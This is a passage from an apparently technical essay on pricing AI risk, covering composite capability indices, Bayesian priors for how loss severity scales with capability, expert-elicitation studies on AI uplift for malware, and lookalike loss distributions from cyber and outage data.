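A composite index avoids the correlation problem by combining several measures into one number, which leaves only one b to estimate. But the analyst has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine which system the model treats as more dangerous before they look at any losses. Suppose system A scores one standard deviation above average on capability and one below on autonomy, while system B is the reverse. With equal weights, both score zero, so the severity model gives them the same σ. With 70% of the weight on capability and 30% on autonomy,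 A scores 0.4 and B scores −0.4.

Fitting the weights to the losses would turn the composite back into a regression on several correlated indices. Principal component analysis instead sets the weights by how the indices vary together, but an index that rises with all the others may have no effect on harm.

A composite makes more sense when its parts measure the same thing. If two test suites measure the same ability with independent errors of equal size, their average has half the error variance of either. The ECI combines benchmarks partly for this reason, and Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and its component benchmarks. Autonomy and deployment scale are different causes, so they should stay out of a capability composite.

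### Experts and similar risks

Before seeing the losses, a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values of b are plausible. Suppose the prior for b is centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the incidents alone give an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.3. The combined estimate is 0.36. With so little data, the result depends mainly on the prior, so the source of the prior matters a great deal.

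Expert judgement is one source of data for separating the indices. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group using a language model would be to develop and deploy malware successfully. For each question, they showed the experts the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The experts made an estimate, discussed it with their group and then revised it. The estimated probability was 25% without AI, 30–35% with the models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

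These estimates come from only a few people. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped the answers of two people who had misread the question. The remaining answers still varied widely. The estimates also concern how often attacks succeed, not how severe they are. If the chance of success rises from 25% to 50%, the number of successful attacks doubles, but each could do as much damage as before. The study's attack scenario had six steps, ending with the economic damage per attack, and the experts estimated only the malware step.

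The same procedure could produce a prior for b. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends it to all the parameters of a risk model, with two rounds of estimates at each of five capability levels. Experts could estimate a typical loss, although few have an intuition about σ. If ξ is 0.5, the median excess is 0.83 × σ. If an expert thinks this median would rise from $0.8 million to $1.6 million when horizons grow tenfold, the estimate implies that σ would double, which means that b is 0.3.

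Similar risks are the other source. Perrier's earlier paper, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting with the loss distribution of a comparable non-AI process, then refitting it as AI data arrive. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that cloud outages and similar events are the only available basis for estimating how strongly extreme losses coincide in catastrophes that hit many AI customers at once.

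*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses data from related fields more cautiously. It compares its range of severities with documented losses, from small customer-service disputes to outages costing hundreds of millions of dollars, to check that the range is plausible. It does not estimate claim rates for AI agents from cyber or software records.

That caution applies even more to b. Cyber claims and software outages can suggest a reasonable range for ξ and a starting value for σ, but past outages don't show how severity changes when a time horizon grows tenfold. Until insurers have enough claims that record which model was involved and what permissions it had, the prior for b has to come mostly from experts, and an insurer should check how much its prices change when that prior does.
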